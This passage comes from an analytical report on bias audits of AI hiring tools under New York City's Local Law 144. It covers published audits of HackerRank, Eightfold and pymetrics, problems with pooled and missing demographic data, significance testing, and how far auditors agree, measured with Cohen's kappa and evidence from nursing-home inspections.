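Some of the precise criteria also depend on federal rules that may soon be rescinded. Q.H requires significance calculations to satisfy the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that those guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind its part of them. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected in its agenda that final action would come in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, and said the change would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate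 Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

Local Law 144 defines its race and sex categories as those that employers must report to the EEOC. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after* (2026) describes a Trump administration effort to abolish that reporting duty. If it succeeds, New York may have to write its own list of categories. The formula for the impact ratio would be unaffected, since the city's rules state it in full.

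### Reading a published opinion

HackerRank sells coding tests that employers give to job applicants. One of its systems flags applicants who seem to have had outside help, and the employer then reviews the flagged attempts. Brown (2024), in *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System*, gives BABL AI's opinion on the system, dated 22 July 2024, and passes it on all fourteen criteria. Shea Brown, the lead auditor, is also one of Lam's co-authors, so the report shows how people who helped write the criteria apply them.

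A "PASS" opinion means only that the company's bias testing and results comply with the criteria in all material respects. It does not certify that the system is free of bias or establish whether Local Law 144 covers the system.

The favourable outcome here is not being flagged. Black applicants avoided a flag 76.2% of the time and Hispanic applicants, the group with the highest rate, 86.0%. The ratio is 0.886, which is above four-fifths. But the system flagged 23.8% of Black applicants and 14.0% of Hispanic applicants, so Black applicants were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. Basing the ratio on flags would have shown a much larger disparity. The rates alone can't show whether the flags were correct, so they don't prove that the system is unfair. They do show that the result depends heavily on Q.D.1, and the report gives no reason for the choice of outcome.

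It also reports no significance results, although Q.H receives a pass. A reader can calculate them. A neutral system would produce a gap this large between 1,070 Black and 1,127 Hispanic applicants less than once in 100 million tries. The gap between men and women is small enough that it could be due to chance. HackerRank's system is therefore a real example of the large employer in the table above, where the gap passes the four-fifths rule but is highly statistically significant.

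Several other passes are hard to check from the report:

- HackerRank did not have applicants' own statements of their race and sex, so it guessed them from their names. The city's guidance says that inferred data "cannot be used to conduct a bias audit". Lam and colleagues say that conversations with the regulators suggested an exception for test data, and Brown treats the data as probably falling under it, at the department's discretion.
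- Q.B.2 allows test data only if historical data are insufficient. The justification that the report quotes from HackerRank explains why it used a particular kind of name-guessing software, and does not address that point.
- Q.G.2 and Q.G.3 require the company to show the uncertainty in its ratios, including errors from guessing. The published table has no error ranges.
- The company last tested the system on 10 May 2023, more than 14 months before the opinion. Q.B.3 generally requires testing within a year of the audit's start, and the report does not give a start date.

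Brown states that the information printed under each criterion is not the documentary evidence, so the auditors may have seen good answers to all of these points. The report also notes the inferred labels and limited data, and warns readers to interpret the results accordingly. These disclosures are useful, but readers must still trust the auditor on matters that public criteria were supposed to open to scrutiny.

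The tables contain mistakes as well. The report gives the ratio for Black applicants as 0.866, but 0.762 ÷ 0.860 is 0.886. It lists 807 Black men and 807 Black women with identical rates, a total of 1,614 people, but the table by race has only 1,070 Black applicants. In the most serious mistake, somebody seems to have swapped the labels for white and Asian applicants in one of the tables, so a reader cannot tell which group the system flagged more often. The table by race lists 1,184 Asian applicants, who avoided a flag about 84% of the time, and 1,797 white applicants, who avoided one about 77% of the time. The table by race and sex lists 1,621 Asian applicants with rates of about 77% and 1,100 white applicants with rates of about 84%.

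These errors may have been introduced when someone copied the report to HackerRank's help pages. The wrong ratio is trivial, but swapped groups could change a reader's conclusion, which is the usual test of a material error. Whether Asian men and Asian women add up to no more than all Asian applicants is fully observable, but none of the fourteen criteria requires checking it.

On the same day, BABL AI passed another HackerRank product, which checks webcam pictures for signs of cheating, such as an applicant who is out of view or not alone. *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (Brown, 2024) reports an impact ratio of exactly 1.000 for every group. HackerRank had too little data of its own, so it used FairFace, a public collection of face photographs from Flickr. The published rates show only that the software found a face in each picture. The system can also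 flag an applicant when it classifies faces seen at different times during a test as different people, and single photographs of strangers cannot show how often it does so wrongly, or for whom. In a note on the data criterion, the report defines a "Minor Qualification" as evidence that is "minimally sufficient" and has significant limitations, but an employer's summary table would show a perfect ratio for every group.

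## What the published New York audits tell a reader

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 bias audits posted under Local Law 144, including HackerRank's. The audits contain many exact figures, but a reader can rarely tell from them how a tool treats a particular employer's applicants.

### How the researchers found and coded the audits

The researchers knew of no public list of the audits, so six of them spent hundreds of hours searching for them. They began when the law took effect in July 2023 and collected audits published up to early November 2024. They searched employers' careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies, and auditors' own websites. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the team saved permanent copies. They excluded one report that disappeared before they had saved it.

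Researchers found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations and written by 11 auditors. They counted each combination of organisation, vendor, auditor, year, tool and job as one audit, which gave 116 audits. One report can therefore contain many audits, and an auditor whose reports contain many has a large influence on any percentage of audits.

The team put every published result into one dataset, with a row for each group of applicants, and checked each entry against the original. Some reports were inconsistent, for instance giving a selection rate that did not match the numbers beside it. The team recorded such figures as published. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, whose staff had already criticised such audits as incomplete. But the data and code are public, so others can check the coding.

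### Ratios below 0.8 and above 1

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio (a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate) was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than 0.8 times the white rate. The other 59% showed no clear pattern.

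The 53% figure is less serious than it sounds, because each audit contains many ratios. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), collected 386 ratios from 13 reports, and 96% of them were above 0.8. If every ratio had an independent 4% chance of being 0.8 or lower, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of containing at least one that low. Small groups can also produce low ratios by chance. Suppose a neutral tool selects half of all applicants, and there are 100 applicants in each of the 14 combinations of sex and race. By chance alone, the highest selection rate among the groups will typically be about 58% and the lowest about 42%, for a ratio of roughly 0.7.

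In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1. The law defines the ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so it cannot exceed 1. Most of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, and covered tools made by HireVue and used by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. Because of how DCI combined its data, it sometimes compared groups with one that did not have the highest rate. In the only other case, the auditor seems to have picked the group with the highest rate among those with at least 2% of applicants, and then published ratios for smaller groups too.

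That choice can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of the largest group and 45% of a third group. If the largest group is the basis, the small group's ratio is 1.2 and the third group's is 0.9. If the small group is the basis, the third group's ratio falls to 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. The auditors evidently did not agree on how the city's exemption for very small groups affected the comparison.

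### Exact figures from invented scores

Three-quarters of the 44 reports used historical data and 16% used test data. For the other 9%, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which. The test data varied widely in quality. In at least one audit, a Python function generated the scores by picking numbers at random from a range, each equally likely.

When scores are random, about half of any large group will score above the median, so the group's ratio will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does. An auditor who applied the city's formula correctly to such scores would still be describing the random-number function rather than the tool. Another audit that relied only on test data included a dashboard that rated results green, yellow or red, and every result was green.

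### When nobody knows an applicant's race or sex

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and the published ratios leave these applicants out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far including them could move each ratio.

Suppose a group has *n* known members, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* applicants whose group is unknown. The group's rate is lowest if all *x* belong to it and the tool selected none of them. It is highest if all *x* belong to it and the tool selected every one:

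*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Dividing both ends of the range by the highest group's rate gives limits for the ratio. For example, a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and another 50 applicants did not give their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.8.

| The 50 unknown applicants | Women's rate | Women's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 40 / 100 = 40% | 0.80 |
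| All women, none selected | 40 / 150 = 26.7% | 0.53 |
| All women, all selected | 90 / 150 = 60% | 1.20 |

So the true ratio could lie anywhere between 0.53 and 1.20. (At the upper end women would be the highest group, and under the legal definition men would have a ratio of 0.83.)

These limits assume that everyone with missing data belongs to the same group and that the other groups' rates stay the same. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this is unlikely. Dividing the unknown applicants between groups can also produce slightly wider limits. If 38 of them were women whom the tool rejected and 12 were men whom it selected, the women's ratio would be 0.52. If 25 were women whom it selected and 25 were men whom it rejected, the ratio would be 1.30.

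The lower limit equals the published ratio multiplied by *n* / (*n* + *x*). Even a group with a ratio of 1 has a lower limit below 0.8 if the number of unknown applicants exceeds a quarter of the group's known members. In a small group, a few unknown applicants are enough for this, which helps explain why 70% of the ratios had a lower limit below 0.8.

A milder assumption is that the unknown applicants are split among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example, 25 of the 50 would be women, and the limits would narrow to 0.64 and 1.04. Across the audits, the share of lower limits below 0.8 falls from 70% to 28%. But the research that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed suggests that people who withhold their race or sex are unlikely to resemble those who give it. The milder lower limit also still assumes that the tool rejected every unknown member of the group. Each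 percentage is the share of ratios for which the published data, under the assumption used, cannot rule out a value below 0.8, not an estimate of how many tools are biased.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also publish the tool's selection rate among applicants of unknown race or sex, which might narrow the range of possible ratios. In this example it would hardly help, because even if readers knew that the tool had selected exactly 25 of the 50, the ratio could still be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.30. Guessing people's groups from other information can also leave a wide range. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) uses the width of such a range to measure what the data leave uncertain. In its lending example, the range stayed wide even when applicants' location and income were used to infer their group.

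A recent audit shows how much demographic data can be missing. Eightfold sells software that rates job candidates from zero to five stars. *Responsible AI* (2026), a page on the company's website, displays "We passed" above the results of its 2026 audit by BABL AI. The ratio for men is 0.962, based on 23.8 million records. Gender is unknown for another 75.0 million records, or 76% of the total, and race is unknown for 85.6 million, or 85%.

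Under the strong assumption, the men's ratio could be anywhere between 0.15 and 1.50, which is too wide a range to be useful. It is more informative to calculate how different the unknown candidates would have to be to bring the overall ratio for men below 0.8. Suppose they divide between men and women as the known candidates do, and the unknown women reach the median as often as the known women, 62.8% of the time. The unknown men would then have to reach it less than about 47% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the known men. A gap of 16 percentage points between men and women who withheld their gender seems unlikely when the gap among the other candidates is about 2 points. The result for gender is therefore fairly reassuring, but readers have to do this calculation themselves to learn that.

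Eightfold's commentary states that women scored higher than men in every racial and ethnic group, but its table gives Asian women a rate of 62.1% and Asian men 64.1%. It also counts candidates "at or above" the median, while the city's rule counts only those above it. Because there are only eleven possible star ratings, many candidates may tie at the median, so the two methods could give quite different rates.

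### One audit for many employers

Local Law 144 lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and each employer can then post the result. The trading firm Jump Trading has posted on its website a *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) for Eightfold's software, which BABL AI wrote and addressed to Eightfold. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data, if any, was in the audit it had posted.

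Pooling data across employers can hide bias. Suppose two employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. The tool selects 60 men and 40 women at the first employer, and 40 men and 60 women at the second. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.67 at each employer, but 1.0 when the data are pooled.

Pooling can also create a gap that no single employer has. If one employer has 80 male and 20 female applicants and selects 80% of each group, and another has 20 men and 80 women and selects 20% of each, together they select 68 of 100 men and 32 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.47.

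There is good evidence that pooling hides real disparities. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, a company whose software recommends applicants based on how they play online games. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, and pymetrics agreed that it could not edit or veto the research. In the pooled data, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and every other racial group also had a ratio above 0.8.

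Bommasani and colleagues then analysed each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for testing many positions at once. About 10.6% of the positions they could test had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Race was missing for most applicants, so these results cover only those who gave it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, and note that New York's official example appears to merge data from different employers.

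The New York audit of pymetrics pooled data across employers. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), which the media company Paramount posted on its website, covers applications made in 2022 to employers with a presence in the city. It reports a ratio of 0.915 for Black applicants and a pass for the tool on every criterion, but has no separate figures for Paramount. It leaves out 200,486 applicants of unknown sex and race.

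Its tables also contradict each other. The table by sex lists 197,821 men and 250,692 women. The table by sex and race lists 237,416 men, more men than the first table has in total, and 186,071 women. Somebody probably swapped the labels "male" and "female" in one of them. The error is more likely in the table by sex, because the data that Bommasani and colleagues obtained contain more men than women. If so, the slightly low ratio of 0.975 that this table gives for women is actually the ratio for men.

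The rates by race look wrong as well. The table by race includes thousands of people whose sex is unknown, and the table by sex and race excludes them, yet the two tables imply almost exactly the same number of selected applicants in each racial group. Either the tool selected almost none of these people, or somebody counted them as applicants but not among those selected. Leaving them out of both counts would raise the ratio for Black applicants from 0.915 to about 0.94. Neither mistake would take a ratio below 0.8, but because of the first, the audit probably misidentifies which sex the tool favoured.

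Gerchick and colleagues also describe "silent duplicates", identical results that appear more than once without explanation. Some appear in different employers' reports, and others appear twice in one report under different cut-offs. All of them were in DCI's audits, and all but one concerned HireVue's tools. Pooled data may be the cause, since employers that post the same pooled analysis will publish the same numbers. A job seeker might take the match as a sign that two employers treat applicants equally well, when both have posted the same result. The duplicates also mean that the 116 audits are not all independent evidence.

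### What Eticas learned from automating the audit

Eticas, an auditing company, has built software that runs New York's bias calculations, so the formula must be definite enough for a computer to apply. But Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe several problems that the software could not solve. They sell a broader audit product, which gives them a reason to point out the law's limits.

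The law does not limit the age or origin of the data used in an audit, and the mix of applicants in some published audits made researchers suspect that the data were not from New York. They propose using only historical data from the past 12 months of hiring relevant to the city. This would make audits more comparable, but it would leave small employers with even less data.

Another is the exemption for groups with less than 2% of the data. In the census figures that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino cite, women of two or more races make up 1.83% of New York's population and men 1.57%. An employer whose applicants mirrored the city could leave both groups out of its ratios, though together they are 3.4% of the population. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want to abolish the rule, but that would bring back unstable ratios. The rule's flaw is that its threshold is a share of the data instead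 of a number of people. The pymetrics audit gave no ratio for 8,693 applicants of two or more races because they were 1.96% of the sample, yet the exemption would not cover a group of two people at an employer with 100 applicants.

The software also depends on data from the company under audit, so a stricter formula would not help if the company supplied false data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators check that the data are real by running a small random sample of audited systems jointly with the developers and auditors.

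### Faults that better criteria could repair

Several of these faults have simple remedies that an auditor could verify.

| Fault | Possible criterion |
|---|---|
| Ratios above 1 | The basis for comparison is the group with the highest rate among those for which the auditor publishes a ratio |
| Invented scores | Test data are the audited tool's own outputs for people similar to its real applicants |
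| Duplicate results | Each analysis has an identifier, and each report gives the employer's share of the data |
| Large groups left out | The auditor may leave out a group only if it has fewer than a set number of people |
| Contradictory tables | The auditor confirms that the subgroups add up to no more than the total |

Clearer criteria would not remove every mistake. The law already requires employers to disclose when they first used a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date in 86% of the audits. They also could not identify the job in 62%, but the law does not explicitly require that information.

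Better criteria could only partly fix the problems caused by pooling and missing data. A criterion could require a separate ratio for each position, but many positions have so few applicants that chance could easily produce a low ratio. Auditors would need to publish the pooled and separate results together, with significance tests, and somebody would have to weigh them. A criterion could not make applicants disclose their race, but it could require auditors to publish limits like those for the 50 unknown applicants, which would at least show readers how little some ratios establish.

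### Faults that no better ratio could repair

A tool's impact ratio covers only one step in hiring. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino compare relying on it to judging a dish by a single ingredient. Suppose an employer's advertisements bring in 900 men and 100 women, and the tool selects half of each. The ratio is a perfect 1.0, but managers then choose among 450 men and 50 women. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of a public employment agency, follows candidates through several stages of recruitment. An auditor could calculate a ratio for the whole process, from application to job offer, but that figure would not show which stage caused a gap.

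Equal rates also do not show that a tool judges people well. A tool that selected applicants at random would ignore their qualifications and still have a ratio close to 1 for every large group. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino ask whether the law aims for proportional outcomes or for equal treatment of individuals. Choosing between these aims is a value judgment, as it was in the dispute over COMPAS.

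Finally, readers have to understand the figures. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, showed 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard with four measures of fairness, including the impact ratio. Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly identified the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic they had chosen. But the median score on a test of how the dashboard and its measures worked was 43%, and the HR employees did no better than the job seekers. People who already felt familiar with such measures were more confident but scored little better. The data were artificial and the participants had nothing at stake, so real job seekers might take more care. But real job seekers would usually work from a published table instead of a dashboard designed to help them. The researchers themselves at one point describe a high impact ratio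 as a sign of unfairness, the reverse of their own definition.

A plain verdict would save readers from having to interpret the figures themselves, but the verdicts published so far are not very informative. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool in any respect, and it passed some tools even though data on race or sex was missing for most applicants. Much as Lam and colleagues do, Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors reach a determination under clear guidelines for turning figures into a conclusion, and that these guidelines be published with the audit. The guidelines would have to specify how low a ratio can fall and how much data can be missing before a tool can no longer pass, since New York's law sets neither limit.

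## Whether precise requirements make auditors agree

Published guidelines for reaching a verdict would help readers only if different auditors following them reached the same verdict. New York's experience with Local Law 144 is a rough test, because city and state officials have both reviewed the same employers' audits under that law.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had checked the bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same set and found at least 17 potential cases.

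The Comptroller mainly blamed careless review. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" and could consult the city's technology office, but its officials neither used the workbook nor consulted the office when they decided whether a company had broken the law. Other parts of the department's work had similar faults; for example, three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) infers that the department's review criteria had gaps and did not cover the whole law.

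Unclear requirements may still explain part of the difference. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, data and methods, and public posting. (Both work for DCI, the consultancy behind most of the audits in which Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1.) Deciding whether an auditor was independent enough can take interpretation, unlike checking whether a company has posted a summary.

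No one has shown that the state's count was right, either. The department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to investigate all 17 cases fully, though it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. If its officials reviewed the same 32 companies again with the workbook, a count close to the state's would suggest that carelessness caused the original gap, while a persistent gap would suggest that the law's wording did.

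### A significance test without a hypothesis

The city's rules are unclear about when auditors may use test data, because this depends on the term "statistically significant", which the rules don't define. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) shows that the term allows opposite outcomes.

A significance test begins with a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and keeps it unless the evidence against it is strong. Let *g* be the amount by which a tool falls short of a requirement, so that the tool complies when *g* is zero or less. An auditor can start from either of two presumptions:

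- The tool complies (*g* ≤ 0), and someone has to prove that it does not.
- The tool does not comply (*g* > 0), and the employer has to prove that it does.

Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so suppose that two auditors borrow the four-fifths rule and require a true impact ratio of at least 0.8. The tool selects 50 of 100 men and 43 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.86. One auditor presumes compliance, sees no evidence against the tool and passes it. The other presumes non-compliance and fails it, because a tool with a true ratio of exactly 0.8 would do at least this well by chance about 32% of the time, far above the usual limit of 5%.

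The auditors had the same data, threshold and significance level. If 50 of the 100 male applicants were selected, the auditors would disagree whenever 31 to 50 of the 100 female applicants were selected. The ratio is 1.0 when 50 women are selected, but 100 applicants of each sex are too few to rule out a true ratio below 0.8. The employer would need about 1,220 applicants of each sex for a ratio of 0.86 to satisfy the stricter auditor.

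The presumption also affects how much data employers hand over. Cen and Alur point out that if auditors presume compliance, an employer has no reason to provide more data than it must, since more data can only help to prove a violation. If auditors presume non-compliance, the employer has a strong reason to provide more.

An auditor's presumption about whether a tool complies can even determine which data the auditor uses. If the tool is fair, an auditor who presumes compliance could always claim to need test data, while one who presumes noncompliance could use the historical data once there was enough of it.

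Auditors also choose whether to correct for the number of tests they run. Suppose an auditor compares ten pairs of groups, each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the auditor will find at least one significant gap in a neutral tool about 40% of the time. An auditor who corrects by testing each pair at 0.5% will find one about 5% of the time. Cen and Alur list multiple testing among the problems their framework leaves open.

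This example supports making requirements precise. "Statistically significant" is a technical term, but in these rules it is about as vague as "effective". A drafter could specify the presumption, the threshold, the significance level and the correction for multiple tests in a few lines. Two auditors with the same counts would then have to agree. Lawmakers should choose the presumption, because it determines who bears the burden of proof.

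### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of findings on which two auditors agree. It can be misleading, because two auditors who mark nearly everything as "met" will agree most of the time even if neither reads the evidence. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed share of findings on which the auditors agree. *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each auditor kept the same totals of "met" and "not met" findings but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

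Suppose two auditors each make 100 findings and agree on 90 of them.

| Findings | Both "met" | Auditors differ | Both "not met" | *P*ₒ | *P*ₑ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Mostly "met" | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

(In each row, the ten disagreements split evenly between the auditors.)

Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested AI coding agents and found some kinds of violation so rarely that kappa fell below zero despite high raw agreement. *SpecEval* (2025), which checked whether language models follow their developers' written rules, got low kappas for the same reason and relied on comparisons between kappas instead of their absolute size. But a low kappa can still be a useful warning. The auditors in the second row each found five failures and agreed on none of them, which matters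 to a reader who wants to know what is wrong with a system.

The same calculation shows roughly how much New York's state and city officials disagreed. If the state's 17 potential violations were at 17 different companies, including the one where the city found a violation, the two reviews agreed on 16 of the 32 companies and kappa is about 0.06. If the 17 were concentrated in five companies, again including the city's, the reviews agreed on 28 of 32, or 88%, but kappa is only about 0.30.

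### Thirty-one broad standards

The best evidence that precision can reduce agreement comes from *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995), which compared nursing home inspections in Australia and the United States. Australia introduced 31 broad standards in 1987, including a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity. The United States had more than 500 narrower federal standards by 1986, and state rules brought the total to over a thousand for most inspectors. Braithwaite and Braithwaite at first expected the Australian standards to be unreliable.

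The Australian study used a sample of 50 homes in two states. An experienced nurse visited each home at the same time as the official team of two or three inspectors, and the nurse and the inspectors were not allowed to discuss the standards during the visit. The nurse and the team then separately graded every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required".

The nurse and the team gave the same grade for homelike environment in 88% of homes, and in 94% after comparing notes. The reliability coefficient for a home's total score was 0.93, where 1 means perfect consistency. Easy passes do not explain these results, because the sample leaned towards homes with problems, 12 of the 31 standards were each met by fewer than half of the homes, and the nurse and the team agreed as readily on failures as on passes.

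Three American studies had compared pairs of inspections:

| State | Homes | Gap between inspections | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About 30 days | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 deficiencies |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |

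Braithwaite and Braithwaite explain the difference from what they and their colleagues saw at 103 inspections. They argue that "the pursuit of the reliability of parts causes the unreliability of the whole." American inspectors could not check a thousand regulations in one visit, so they formed an impression of what was wrong, searched for a regulation to cite, and marked most of the others as met without discussing them. Two teams that saw the same neglect might therefore cite different rules, or one team might cite three and the other none. Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards in turn, and had to explain each grade to the home's managers.

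Inspectors also ignored precise rules when applying them made no sense. In Chicago, one inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms that shared a toilet, which the regulations prohibited. Neither of them could use the toilet, and moving either would have upset them, so the inspector let it pass but warned the managers that another inspector might not. Two inspectors could therefore have reached opposite results even though the rule was clear. Under the Australian standards, both would have asked what was best for the residents.

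The other explanations concern how inspectors gathered evidence. Australian inspectors had no fixed protocols and no random samples, so they could follow up signs of neglect wherever they saw them. They also relied heavily on what residents told them. Inspectors can agree on whether residents like the food even if they never agree on what good food is.

### How far the comparison holds

Braithwaite and Braithwaite admit that their claim about the two countries "may simply not be true", since all the studies were small and had design flaws. One problem is that the Australian percentages count every grade, including those where both sides found a standard met, while the American ones count only the deficiencies that at least one team cited. Two invented pairs of inspections show how much the choice of measure matters. In the first, each team cites 20 of 500 standards and 8 citations match,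 so agreement is 95% by the Australian measure and 25% by the American one. In the second, each side finds 13 of 31 standards unmet, about the average in the Australian sample, and 11 of them match, so agreement is 87% by the Australian measure and 73% by the American one.

| | Same finding on a standard | Share of cited failures that both cited | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 standards | 95% | 25% | 0.38 |
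| 31 standards | 87% | 73% | 0.74 |

The inspectors with 500 standards look more consistent on the Australian measure, but the Australian inspectors, who have 31 standards, are much more consistent on the other two. The Australian advantage would therefore probably hold in a fair comparison, but the published percentages don't show how large it is.

The timing of visits also matters. The American teams that visited homes together agreed on 58% of deficiencies, far more than those that visited separately. Braithwaite and Braithwaite reply that homes should have corrected some faults before a second visit, but in Wisconsin and Tennessee the second team found more faults than the first. Corrections are therefore an unlikely cause of the disagreement, although a home can also get worse in a month.

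The Australian standards were broader than the American ones, but there were also far fewer of them (31 compared with 500), and the shorter list may have mattered more. In an early Wisconsin project, pairs of professionals rated nine homes on only 11 criteria, with a reliability coefficient of 0.78. British researchers who inspected residential care homes twice, four weeks apart, raised the coefficient from 0.38 to 0.67 by keeping only the most reliable items on their checklist. Both results suggest that a short list of well-chosen criteria can be rated reliably. The nursing-home study is therefore a stronger argument against long lists than against precise ones, and Lam and colleagues' 14 criteria for New York are much closer in number to the Australian list than to the American one.

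The Australian inspectors also had a shared understanding of their standards. Government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the wording together, and 93% of the homes' directors of nursing had taken a course on it. When 410 directors graded their own homes, they agreed with the inspectors on 92% of grades. Even so, Braithwaite and Braithwaite doubted that inspectors from different Australian states would agree as well as those who had trained together. AI auditors have much less shared understanding. Over half of the documents in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, do not specify the auditor's role.

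Finally, the Australian teams agreed partly because they did not check very thoroughly. American inspectors who watched nurses hand out medicines often found error rates of 10% or more, and the Australian teams consistently missed such errors. If one Australian team had checked the medicines and the other had not, they would have agreed less, but the first team's findings would have been more accurate.

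### Many findings, one verdict

When a system has to meet every criterion, even rare mistakes can lead two auditors to different verdicts, and the number of criteria affects how often this happens. Under the earlier assumption that each auditor wrongly fails a met criterion 2% of the time, with independent errors, a system that meets all *n* criteria passes with probability *p* = 0.98ⁿ, and two auditors agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

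| Criteria | A sound system passes | Two auditors agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 96% |
| 14 | 75% | 63% |
| 31 | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 13% | 77% |

The auditors agree more often with 100 criteria than with 14, but only because both usually fail a system that deserves to pass. They rarely pass a system that should fail. If a system misses one of 14 criteria and the auditor wrongly passes an unmet criterion 2% of the time, the system passes overall only about 1.5% of the time. Requiring systems to meet every criterion therefore protects the public well against bad systems, but also fails many good ones.

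The 63% agreement on sound systems is only what chance predicts, because the auditors' errors are unrelated, so kappa is exactly zero. If half of the systems had faults so obvious that both auditors always failed them, agreement would rise to 81% and kappa to about 0.60, although the auditors would be no more careful. A study of auditor agreement therefore needs a realistic mix of good and bad systems, or its results will be of little use for judging ordinary audits.

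New York's published audits do not match the second row of the table. At that error rate, about a quarter of sound tools would fail on the first attempt, yet Gerchick and colleagues found no failed tool in BABL AI's audits. The firm's screening of clients may explain this, or auditors' errors may mostly favour the client. If two auditors passed every tool, they would agree 100% of the time, and kappa could not reveal a problem because it would be zero divided by zero.

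Two auditors may also agree because they make the same mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it examines. Such an auditor is likely to share the system's blind spots. The same applies to two human auditors who read evidence with the same AI tool. Suppose each misses a certain fault 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, they agree in 82% of cases and both miss the fault in 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they agree more often, in 91% of cases, but both miss the fault in 5.5%.

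### Evidence from people who score AI companies

We found no study that compared separate AI auditors' opinions on the same file. Such studies are rare in other fields too. Braithwaite and Braithwaite knew of almost none for any kind of regulatory inspection, and thought agencies feared giving defence lawyers proof of arbitrary judgements. In a paper on goal-based and rule-based regulation, the UK Government also found little systematic research on how the two approaches work in practice, and noted that most real systems mix them. The nearest evidence on AI comes from researchers who score companies or software against written criteria.

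For *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. Their scores matched on 60% of the controls and were within one point on 96.7%. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58 or 0.73 depending on the amount of credit. Most disagreements arose where a document described a control but the assessors could not inspect the control itself. For example, the documentation might mention a vulnerability scan without showing that developers had to run it before a release. The precise scale alone did not prevent these disagreements, so the framework also has a rule that weak evidence does not count as proof that a control exists.

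Ambiguous wording causes disagreement as well. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators and found that the commitments' vague language was a core source of initial disagreement between scorers. The researchers responded by writing specific, measurable criteria as they went along. This directly supports precision, though some of the new criteria still required judgement, such as whether a company "adequately" resources its trust and safety team. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses detailed checklists and still warns that reasonable evaluators might differ over whether a company has "partially" (scored 25%) or "moderately" (scored 50%) addressed a point.

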